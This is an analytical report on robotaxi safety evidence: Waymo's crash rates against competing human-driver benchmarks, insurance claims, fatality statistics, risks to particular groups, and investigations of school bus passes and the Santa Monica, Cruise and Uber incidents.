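Waymos rarely run into the back of other cars. In the Institute's two-vehicle comparison, Waymos rear-ended other vehicles twice, a rate ratio of 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37). Other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 13 times, a ratio of 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03). Jang found a similar pattern in the more severe rear-end crashes across all companies, with about 12 driverless cars striking for every 100 struck, compared with equal numbers among human drivers.

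Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those, the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or a red light. The article classified only four of the 78 as having mixed or unclear fault.

Companies write these reports themselves, which is a reason for some caution. Jang used a language model to work out from the narratives which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these. Jang therefore used the contact data for the main result. The Institute and Understanding AI relied on the narratives, though people may be better than the model at seeing past a company's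 wording.

A driverless car that is hit from behind may still be partly at fault. Understanding AI's reviewer found cases in which a Waymo had stopped in a no-stopping zone or braked for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. Such cases put the people following the car at risk, and motorcyclists have the least protection. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was pulling into a parking lot, was thrown in front of another car, and died.

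Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car. In October 2025 a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways drove onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge by mistake and stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The safety figures exclude the crash because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo says it counts only crashes with contact because police data don't list untouched vehicles either, so the rule treats its cars and human drivers alike. But if driverless cars stop in odd places more often than people do, the figures will miss some of the resulting harm.

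### Insurance claims

Liability claims give a partial view of responsibility, since they are demands for payment from people who say the car harmed them. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in this comparison, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have more safety equipment, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

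The comparison with the newest cars makes it less likely that Waymo's advantage comes only from having modern vehicles. Empty cars probably distort this evidence less too, because a driver who causes a crash can't claim against their own liability insurance anyway. The weaknesses are that Waymo took part in the study and that claims depend on people's willingness to make them. The headline totals also count a pedestrian's broken leg in the same category as a driver's sore neck.

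### Deaths

Neither record can show whether driverless cars kill fewer people. The Institute found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles it studied, but human drivers would have had about 1.1 on average over the same distance in the same areas. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category and doesn't report them separately, because it says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its mileage is now borderline for that purpose. At the Institute's rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Zero or one fatal crash over that distance would show a statistically significant reduction, but two would not.

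In the meantime, Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is a fair test of whether the software would make the mistakes that kill people today, but it can't show whether the software would make new kinds of fatal mistake.

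Even a separate count of deaths in crashes involving Waymos would need careful reading, because it would include people killed by other drivers. In August 2026, after the period covered by the published record, a man in Dallas died when a car hit him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

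### Children, disabled people and neighborhoods

The federal crash form has no field for a victim's disability or ethnicity. Some narratives mention a child, as Waymo's report did after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but these mentions are too scattered to produce a rate. Rates for these groups are also unavailable for human drivers, because of the missing exposure data described earlier.

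The pedestrian total still limits how much worse off any one group could be. Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes are about 7.5% of the expected 93, so by the earlier arithmetic about shares of harm, a group that used to suffer more than 7.5% of pedestrian injuries can't have become worse off. Allowing for chance raises that threshold to about 16%. Children may have suffered more than 7.5% of pedestrian injuries in some cities. People in wheelchairs almost certainly suffered less than that, so the record doesn't show whether they are safer.

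Researchers could do better with existing data only for neighborhoods. Waymo publishes its own mileage, human mileage and human crashes for small squares of the map, along with zip codes for most of its crashes. If Waymo had four injury crashes in an area where human drivers would have had 20, the upper confidence limit on its rate ratio would be about 0.5, which is low enough to show a benefit. The total of 1,024 injury crashes expected of human drivers would be enough for about 50 such areas.

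A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that compare robotaxi and human crash rates by neighborhood or demographic group. The closest was a student project by Wang, Jiang and Jun, *Exploring the Impact of Built Environment Factors on Robotaxi Crash Frequency*, which mapped San Francisco robotaxi crashes from 2019 to January 2025 onto small census areas. In its model, a larger share of Asian residents was associated with somewhat fewer crashes, while the share of Black residents had little association with crash frequency. But the project counted crashes per square kilometer without adjusting for mileage, so an area could have a high figure simply because many robotaxis drive through it. It also had no human baseline.

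Jiao, Baik and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Robotaxi Crash Severity with Geographical Random Forest and the Urban Environment*, analyzed 496 San Francisco crashes and found that crashes tended to be more severe in residential areas than in the mixed and commercial city center. They didn't study who lived in those areas. The self-driving system was switched off in 43.8% of the crashes, so the results partly describe human driving. The study also covers only crashes that happened, so it doesn't measure how likely a crash was.

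### Companies that publish no mileage

All the rates above are Waymo's. American law requires robotaxi companies to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS judged 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, serious enough to count, but without mileage it couldn't tell whether that was many or few.

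Understanding AI found that Tesla blacks out nearly everything important in its crash reports, including the description of what happened. Baidu's Apollo Go in China announced in February 2026 that it had driven over 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data for them.

Jang's method doesn't require mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types, not their frequency. With Waymo removed, the other companies' cars still seem to strike other vehicles much less often than they are struck in severe rear-end crashes, about 14 times for every 100 times struck, although the interval runs from 0 to 45. This is some evidence about how these cars crash, but no evidence that they crash less often than people.

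Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage reports by month and location, with driverless miles listed separately from supervised ones. They also ask for better coding of damage, crash type and injury severity. They don't ask for records of the age or disability of the person hurt.

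## Which human drivers the cars are compared with

Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The Insurance Institute's figure is 1.27. Waymo's cars have 0.67 there, which makes them ten times as safe as human drivers by the first benchmark and a little less than twice as safe by the second. The benchmarks differ because they describe different drivers on different streets, and because Waymo's includes an allowance for crashes that nobody reported to the police.

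### From 1.27 to 6.71

The table goes from the Institute's figure to Waymo's in four steps. The third and fourth rows come from *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Waymo researchers.

| Human drivers counted | Injury crashes per million miles | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Whole urban area, 2022–2024 (the Institute) | 1.27 | – |
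| Whole urban area, 2022 only | 1.39 | 1.09 |
| City of San Francisco only, passenger vehicles, 2022 | 3.98 | 2.9 |
| The same, plus unreported crashes | 5.82 | 1.46 |
| Waymo's current benchmark, weighted by where its cars drive | 6.71 | 1.15 |

The choice of years makes little difference. The Institute's rate was 1.39 in both 2022 and 2023 and fell to 1.09 in 2024. Injury crashes hardly changed that year, but the official estimate of miles driven in the area rose 29%. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports mileage.

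The comparison changes most when it is narrowed from the urban area to the city. The Institute's area includes Oakland and other places around the bay because federal mileage tables are organized by urban area. In 2022 the city had roughly 30% of the area's injury crashes on about 10% of its miles. Waymo's cars drove almost entirely in the city during the Institute's study, so the city is the fairer comparison for those years. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, but say that refining the mileage would take a lot of time and some extra assumptions. Against the city's own 2022 rate of 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles, their 35% reduction for San Francisco would be 73%.

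The next step adds crashes that weren't reported to police. Blincoe and colleagues estimated for NHTSA in 2023 that 32% of non-fatal injury crashes go unreported, so each reported crash represents about 1.47 crashes in total. This national estimate combines a telephone survey, insurance records and other sources, with some data more than a decade old. Waymo concedes that the true share may differ between cities. The Institute filters Waymo's reports instead of adding unreported crashes.

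The last step accounts for where in the city the cars drive. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, also Waymo researchers, divided each county into squares of about half a square mile. They worked out the human crash rate in each square and averaged those rates according to Waymo's mileage:

benchmark = sum of (Waymo's miles in a square × human crash rate in that square) ÷ Waymo's total miles

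In San Francisco, adjusting for where Waymos drove raised the human benchmark injury rate by 38%, because the cars spent much of their time in the dense northeast of the city. The adjustment had lowered the benchmark during the first 100,000 miles, which were mostly in the quieter Sunset district. A company's benchmark can therefore change as its service spreads, even if people drive as before.

A 38% increase on 5.82 would give about 8.0, not 6.71. The service has probably spread into places with fewer crashes since 2024, and Waymo (2026) says it has unified its service area across the San Francisco Bay Area. Today's benchmarks for Phoenix and Los Angeles are also lower than the 2024 adjustments would give, which fits this explanation. Newer crash data may also play a part.

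Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, because its source for human mileage gives only annual averages. Chen and colleagues made this adjustment for San Francisco with 2016 data. Waymos did 40% of their miles between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24% for people, and matching the hours raised the human rate by 5% for injury crashes and 12% for serious ones. A later Waymo study, *Do Time of Day and Day of Week Matter*, uses commercial traffic data to match hours and weekdays in four counties. Matching by hour is sensible, but it also makes the cars look safer by comparing them with people driving at hours when more drivers are drunk or tired.

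### Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin

The next table repeats the comparison for the other cities. The rates are injury crashes per million miles, and the reductions are how much lower Waymo's rate is than each benchmark.

| | Waymo's cars | Waymo's human benchmark | Reduction | The Institute's human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1.33 | 58% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 1.27 | 47% |
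| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 1.73 | 50% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 1.42 | 63% |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark is nearly 1.5 times the Institute's. The correction for unreported crashes would produce about that ratio by itself, so the other differences roughly cancel out. In Austin, Waymo's benchmark is 2.3 times the Institute's, so something else must contribute, probably the difference between city and suburbs again.

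The last column applies the harsh test used earlier on the pedestrian and cyclist figures to everyone in each city. Waymo's cars still come out safer in all four cities, and each difference is statistically significant. How much safer is uncertain, and so is the ranking of the cities, because San Francisco is Waymo's best city by Waymo's benchmark and its worst by the Institute's.

When the Institute applied its own filter to both Waymo and human crashes, it found 81% fewer injury crashes for Waymo across all locations. Waymo's own figure is 82%. The two results are close, even though the human baselines differ by a factor of 2.5, because the Institute counted fewer Waymo crashes as well as fewer human ones.

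The result for serious injuries is the most robust because Waymo does not correct for unreported crashes in that category. Its three serious-injury crashes would still be significantly fewer than expected unless the benchmark of 58 were more than six times too high.

A national average would be a much worse baseline than either of these. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Waymo research reported by Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine.

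### Crashed vehicles and the RAVE checklist

Both benchmarks count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, which avoids the error in Waymo's example of two cars that hit each other. Scanlon and colleagues name five publications that made this error by comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with a human count of crashes. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.78 vehicles per crash, so the error makes a fleet look 78% more dangerous than human drivers when it is equally safe.

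Counting crashes instead of vehicles also distorts comparisons between groups. A crash that injures a pedestrian usually involves only one vehicle, so this hardly changes the human rate for pedestrians, but it roughly halves the rate for two-car collisions. A study that made this mistake would overstate the danger that automated cars pose to people in cars, relative to human drivers, and get the danger to pedestrians about right.

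Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen recommendations for avoiding such problems in *RAVE checklist* (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). The group included researchers from Waymo, Cruise, Swiss Re, several universities and the Insurance Institute, among them people behind both rival benchmarks. They recommend using the same definition of a crash and the same units for the cars and the human drivers, and matching the two on influences such as road type and place. They also recommend measuring uncertainty and being careful about inferring serious crashes from minor ones.

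Another recommendation is to report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Adding 250,000 miles to the average distance between crashes cuts crashes per mile by half if the starting distance is 250,000 miles, but by only 25% if it is 750,000 miles.

When doubt remains, the checklist favors testing how much the result depends on the assumptions, or choosing the assumption that makes the automated car look less safe. This is good advice for judging the average. But the checklist doesn't prescribe particular data or methods, so it can't determine which San Francisco benchmark to use, and none of its fifteen recommendations is to report results separately by who gets hurt.

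### All drivers, or only alert ones

Both benchmarks include all drivers, even those who are drunk, distracted or speeding. Waymo defends this as the way to measure its effect on the status quo. This would be the right baseline for predicting the change in injuries if robotaxis replaced a random sample of today's driving. It is also the only baseline with good public data.

Critics think that comparing the cars with human drivers sets the bar too low. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* says that "safer than humans" is better than nothing but still an unlivable standard. It treats public transit as the better comparison, citing the transport researcher Todd Litman's figure that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. That comparison is reasonable for a city deciding what to fund, but less so for judging whether a given car drives well.

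The main alternative is a sober driver who is paying attention. Waymo's version, called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), models how such a person would respond once a collision threatens. Waymo compares its software with this model when it assesses collision avoidance before a release. It uses this driver because a computer can't get drunk or look at a phone, so doing better than people who do is not much of an achievement.

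Nobody has calculated a crash rate for NIEON drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Scanlon and colleagues describe the transportation researcher Goodall's technique for estimating the crash rate of a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious, but they think such benchmarks need more research.

By Waymo's benchmark, an alert driver would need 82% fewer injury crashes than average to match its cars. If alert drivers had half the average rate, Waymo's reduction compared with them would be 64%. Combined with the harsh test above, the same assumption would leave Waymos no safer than an alert driver in San Francisco or Los Angeles. Combining two pessimistic assumptions is probably too hard on Waymo, but it shows that "safer than an alert driver" is a much less secure claim than "safer than the average driver".

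NIEON also leaves out much of careful driving, and this omission matters for particular groups. It describes how a driver reacts once a conflict has begun, but not how a driver avoids one, for example by slowing down outside a school.

### Drivers of new cars

A robotaxi is usually newer than the cars around it and has better brakes, airbags and sensors. Comparing it with recent human-driven cars helps separate the software's driving from the quality of the vehicle. The insurance study described earlier made this comparison with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and Waymo's advantage hardly shrank.

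The study's figures imply that drivers of the newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. New cars therefore explain only a small part of Waymo's record. People who buy new cars may also be older or more careful, so the vehicles may not account for all of this difference.

### Taxi and ride-hail drivers

When someone orders a robotaxi, the likely alternative is an Uber or a taxi, whose driver works the same streets at similar hours. This is a strong reason to use professional drivers as the baseline, but Waymo says no public source covers both their crashes and their mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

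Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan produced the best-known attempt at a human ride-hail benchmark in 2023. They studied 5.6 million miles of human driving in San Francisco, mostly by ride-hail drivers, and estimated 64.9 crashes per million miles. General Motors and Cruise supported the work. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* says the company used the result as the basis for judging its own driverless fleet.

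For the same city, Scanlon and colleagues estimated between 10.5 and 17.6 crashes of any severity per million miles. The range comes from two estimates of the share of property-damage-only crashes that go unreported, 60% and 84%. They say it's unclear which events Flannagan's team counted as crashes, so the gap could mean that their own figure is too low, that the ride-hail study included smaller bumps, or both.

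A fleet with 30 crashes per million miles would crash 54% less often than the ride-hail drivers but at least 70% more often than the drivers in the Waymo researchers' estimate. A company that picked its baseline after seeing its own crash rate could make almost any record look good. Injury crashes and airbag deployments are therefore better measures than all crashes together.

Rates per mile also leave out any extra driving. According to Streetsblog, Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars. Even if that meant 15% more miles in total, Waymo's injury ratio per trip would rise only from 0.18 to about 0.21.

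### The best drivers

A careful driver could object that the average isn't relevant to them, because the robotaxi would replace their own driving, not the average person's. They would want it to beat the best drivers, and a regulator might want the same if the technology can do it.

Crash records are a poor way to find the best drivers. At the average human rate that Waymo uses, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have one about every 22 years. After ten years, nearly two-thirds of average drivers would still have a clean record. A group of people without crashes would therefore include many ordinary drivers who had been lucky.

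Defining good driving by behavior avoids this problem. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) rejects the driving test as a standard because its road portion covers only basic skills in normal conditions, not emergencies. Waymo aimed instead for a "nominal safe driver". That standard is stricter than the all-drivers baseline behind Waymo's public figures, but outsiders can check those figures much more easily.

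### Tesla and the risk subsidy

Waymo's comparisons have weaknesses, but in Tesla's the two sides differ in nearly every respect. Tesla publishes crash rates for privately owned cars driven with its driver-assistance software switched on. The person in the driver's seat has to supervise the software, so the crash rate reflects both of them and can't show how the software would do alone.

Owners also choose where to use the software. If they use it mostly on freeways, where crashes are rarer, it will look safer than it is. In 2023, Goodall reanalyzed Tesla's reports, correcting for road type with a study of everyday driving in the same models. Cars using a higher level of automation had appeared to crash 43% less often than cars using a lower level. After the correction, the difference was 10%.

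Goodall also used surveys of who owns the cars to adjust for drivers' ages, which raised Tesla's reported crash rates by 11%. A direct comparison with the general public was impossible because the reports didn't make clear how severe a crash had to be before Tesla counted it.

Koopman and Widen add the problem of car age, which can create what they call a risk subsidy. Suppose that ordinary cars have 100 crashes over some distance, and that a new model with automatic emergency braking has 60 when a person drives it and 90 with the automation switched on. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes than the average car, although the whole reduction comes from the brakes and switching on the automation raises the risk by half.

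The test for a risk subsidy is to compare the same model with the automation on and off, on the same roads and with similar drivers. Goodall's 11% is the adjustment for drivers' ages, so it isn't evidence of a risk subsidy in Tesla's cars, although Koopman and Widen cite it as an example of automation making a car less safe in this way. Goodall's road-type correction still left a 10% advantage for the higher level of automation, which is weak evidence against a risk subsidy.

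Waymo does not use human drivers in service, so its cars' safety record can't be compared with that of the same cars driven by people. The closest substitute is the insurance comparison with new cars, which suggests that any safety advantage from the car itself is small.

### A human baseline for each group

The choice of benchmark matters even more for people outside cars than for road users overall. The human injury rate in Waymo's benchmark is 2.5 times the Institute's for everyone combined, about 3 times for motorcyclists, 4 times for pedestrians and nearly 5 times for cyclists. This is probably because people walk and cycle most in the dense parts of a city, while a regional average also includes many miles of suburban driving.

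Underreporting of injuries also varies by group. Scanlon and colleagues cite a San Francisco project that matched hospital records with police reports and found no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants, 33% of cyclists and 28% of pedestrians. Waymo applies the same 32% underreporting rate to everyone. Using the local pedestrian figure instead would lower its pedestrian benchmark by about 6%, too little to matter against a 93% reduction. But the correction could change the conclusion for a group with a smaller reduction, or one much less likely to report injuries.

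Human drivers' crash rates also vary by time of day. In the San Francisco data that Chen and colleagues used, human drivers had serious-injury crashes 2.7 times as often per mile between 6:30 pm and 3 am as during the morning commute. A single average therefore can't represent both the drivers a night-shift worker meets walking home and those a child meets walking to school.

Comparing driverless cars with the average for human drivers can be very misleading about the risk to particular groups. Suppose, as an invented example, that human drivers injure 10 pedestrians per million street crossings overall, 30 per million among people over 75, and only 4 per million among children near schools, where drivers slow down. A driverless car injures 8 per million in every group. The car looks 20% safer for everyone when compared with the overall human rate, but compared with the human rate for each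 group, it cuts the risk to older people by nearly three-quarters and doubles the risk to the children.

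## Investigations of single incidents

Nobody has published injury rates for driverless cars around schoolchildren, so most of the public evidence comes from investigations of single incidents. An investigator can find out how a failure happens and whom it endangers, even if it hasn't yet hurt anyone or visibly changed the crash rate.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing where the bus hides them. On September 22, 2025, in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo approached such a bus from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of it. It passed close to children who were getting off and continued down the other side of the bus, past the stop arm. A local television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a school bus (Michigan Public,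 2025), and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), lists only one incident, taken from a media report. NHTSA thought others were very likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo vehicles. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, and Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company would.

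Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software is designed not to block buses and other vehicles that have priority. This caused no such trouble until an update released on August 20 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software had classified it as being in the way. The update may well have improved the cars' predictions overall, but it made the cars behave worse around children getting on and off buses.

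Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17 and filed a recall covering 3,067 cars on December 10. It listed 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Waymo's injury figures could not show the problem, because passing a bus without a collision adds slightly to the mileage but not to the injury count. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, a spokesperson said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That fits Waymo's published data, but it is an average over pedestrians of all ages in all places.

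The lack of collisions is also weak evidence that passing a bus is harmless. Schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 passes, and none is known to have ended in a collision. By the rule of three, up to 12% of such passes could still end in one. Waymo adds that the cars' sensors were working normally and scanning for people during the passes. This is a fair point, since a human who passes a school bus may not have noticed it, but the sensors can't detect a child hidden behind the bus.

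### Passes after the fix

On January 12, 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, one of its cars passed another school bus in Austin while children were getting on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It asked a remote assistant, a Waymo worker who advises the cars from a distance, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the Waymo and one after it.

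This failure differed from the one in the recall. The software correctly stopped the vehicle but could not determine on its own whether the signals were active, and a person gave it the wrong answer. A simple count of illegal passes would combine the two failures, although fixing one would not fix the other.

Two days later, a Waymo passed an Austin bus on a route for children with special needs. The group is too small for anyone to calculate an injury rate, and the incident is on record because the school district reported it. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*) and was urging its bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a stop (Education Week, 2026).

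On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether Waymo's software fix for school bus incidents was adequate. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a recall query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that the total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo's recall filing mentions 13 passes before that date, one of which did not lead to a citation. If NHTSA counted all 13, at least 14 more must have happened after the fix was installed.

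Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behavior around school buses and had "received no citations since March". The cars may still have passed buses without being cited, as happened with the first pass that Waymo knew about. Schools were also closed for about a third of that period.

The timing of the incidents doesn't prove that the fix was useless either. The faulty behavior lasted only about eight weeks before the fix was complete, and NHTSA had much longer to find incidents afterwards. If 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the cars met five times as many stopped buses in that period, the rate per bus would have fallen by 70%. Still, the recall was meant to stop the behavior, and at least one later pass had a cause that the recall didn't address.

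### How often human drivers pass school buses

Waymo said in December 2025 that it believed its software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass buses illegally before deciding on the recall, but its filing gives no figures.

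Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. In the 2024 one-day count run by the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services, about 98,000 bus drivers reported about 66,000 illegal passes, or roughly two for every three buses. A comparison with Waymo, however, needs a rate per car that meets a stopped bus. If each bus met 50 cars a day while it was stopped, about one driver in 75 passed illegally, but if it met 500, about one in 750 did. The survey doesn't count the drivers who stopped, so this rate can't be calculated from its data.

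Waymo's rate is just as uncertain. Education Week reports that Waymo's cars encounter school buses thousands of times each week. If they had 2,000 encounters a week during the eight weeks before the fix was complete, and if all 25 passes recorded in Austin and Atlanta happened then, the cars passed about one bus in 640, which is within the range for human drivers. Unrecorded passes would raise Waymo's rate, and more encounters would lower it.

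In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. That count is needed to calculate how often the cars fail to stop. The rate for human drivers could come from cameras like the ones on the Austin bus, if someone used them to count the drivers who stopped as well as those who didn't.

With both numbers, the comparison would take weeks rather than years. At 2,000 encounters a week, drivers who illegally passed one bus in 750 would do so about 27 times in ten weeks, enough for a useful estimate. Measuring deaths among the same children would take billions of miles of driving. The rate of illegal passes is a reasonable substitute for the rate of harm, since the law exists to keep cars from moving where children are crossing.

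### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance. The car was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone before it braked. It had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet, or about two seconds, earlier.

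The official accounts differ on where the girl came from. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes her running across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the school and the Waymo, describes her getting out of the last of five cars lined up at a stop sign and running between it and the SUV in front. The difference matters because children getting out of a line of cars at drop-off are easier to anticipate than a child running out from behind one badly parked car. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause.

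Waymo says its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same position would have hit her at about 14 mph (McGraw Hill, *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car*, 2026). If both speeds are right, the software may have spared her a much worse injury, because a car has more than five times the kinetic energy at 14 mph that it has at 6 mph.

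A modelled comparison of this kind changes only the driver's response. The car is in the same place, at the same speed, when the child appears. If both drivers braked equally hard, at about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, a delay of 0.3 seconds would produce roughly the gap between 6 and 14 mph. Software quite plausibly reacts that much faster than an attentive person.

But the model takes the 17 mph as given, and a careful person might have been driving more slowly. For a given braking force, the drop in the square of the speed depends only on the distance over which the car brakes:

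(speed before)² − (speed after)² = 2 × deceleration × braking distance

The Waymo braked from 17 mph to 6 mph or less, which reduced the square of its speed by at least 17² − 6² = 253. The speed limit 40 feet earlier was 15 mph. The square of that speed is only 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped the car before it reached her.

A slower human driver could also have avoided her. If the modelled driver needed a full second to react and braked just as hard, a driver who had slowed to 13 mph would have stopped in time. These rough calculations ignore the fact that a slower car would have reached the spot a moment later, when the girl would have been somewhere else. But they show that the result depends heavily on approach speed, which the model does not vary.

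The modelled result is decent evidence that the software reacted well once the girl appeared, but it doesn't show whether the software approached the school as cautiously as a good driver would. NHTSA is investigating whether it did. The agency asked Waymo how often each of its cars had driven through a school zone, but the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

One crash can't test the model either, because nobody can observe how an attentive driver would have responded in the same situation. Researchers could check the model against many filmed conflicts involving human drivers, but it would still describe a typical response, and real attentive drivers would hit the girl at a range of speeds. One crash also isn't enough to estimate how often Waymos hit children. This was the second time one had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo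 Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Without a count of how often the cars encounter children, nobody can tell whether two contacts is a high number.

### Cruise and Uber

In April 2023, Cruise announced that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. On October 2 that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but also hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

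The software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and so pulled the car over, which is often sensible after a minor collision. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November to correct this. It estimated that, with the old software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

At that rate, a fleet would have had at most a 10% chance of running into the problem in its first million miles, so Cruise's early figures were almost no evidence that the problem didn't exist. Even if it happened once every 10 million miles, that would be about half as often as human drivers in Waymo's cities have serious-injury crashes. A fleet with this fault could still have been safer than human drivers on average, but the risk from the fault fell entirely on people who were already under the car or pressed against it.

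A table of crashes would include this as one injury crash that a human driver started. It would not include what the software did afterwards, although Teoh and colleagues say the dragging probably injured her further.

Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging of a pedestrian. On October 24, 2023, California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide. In 2024 it paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA over its incomplete reports and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Reporting the dragging would not have changed Cruise's crash rate, because the incident counted as one crash either way, but regulators needed that detail to see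 that the software had a dangerous fault.

In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The NTSB found that Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks. An investigator could learn from this design, after one death, that everyone who crosses that way is at greater risk, without knowing how many such people the cars had met.

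### Which incidents come to light

Teoh and colleagues warn that famous crashes may not be representative, though the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to shut down both programs. Even if nobody had selected it, a single incident would be a poor guide to frequency, because under a Poisson model one event is compatible with a true average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 events over the same distance. If someone starts counting because of an incident, including that incident biases the rate upward.

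Reporters also cover robotaxis that pass school buses, but hardly ever the human drivers who do the same. Five human drivers passed the Austin bus on January 12, but people outside the city heard about it only because a Waymo did too. News reports can also get the details wrong. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the Waymo stopped behind the bus, but the NTSB found that it was coming from the opposite direction.

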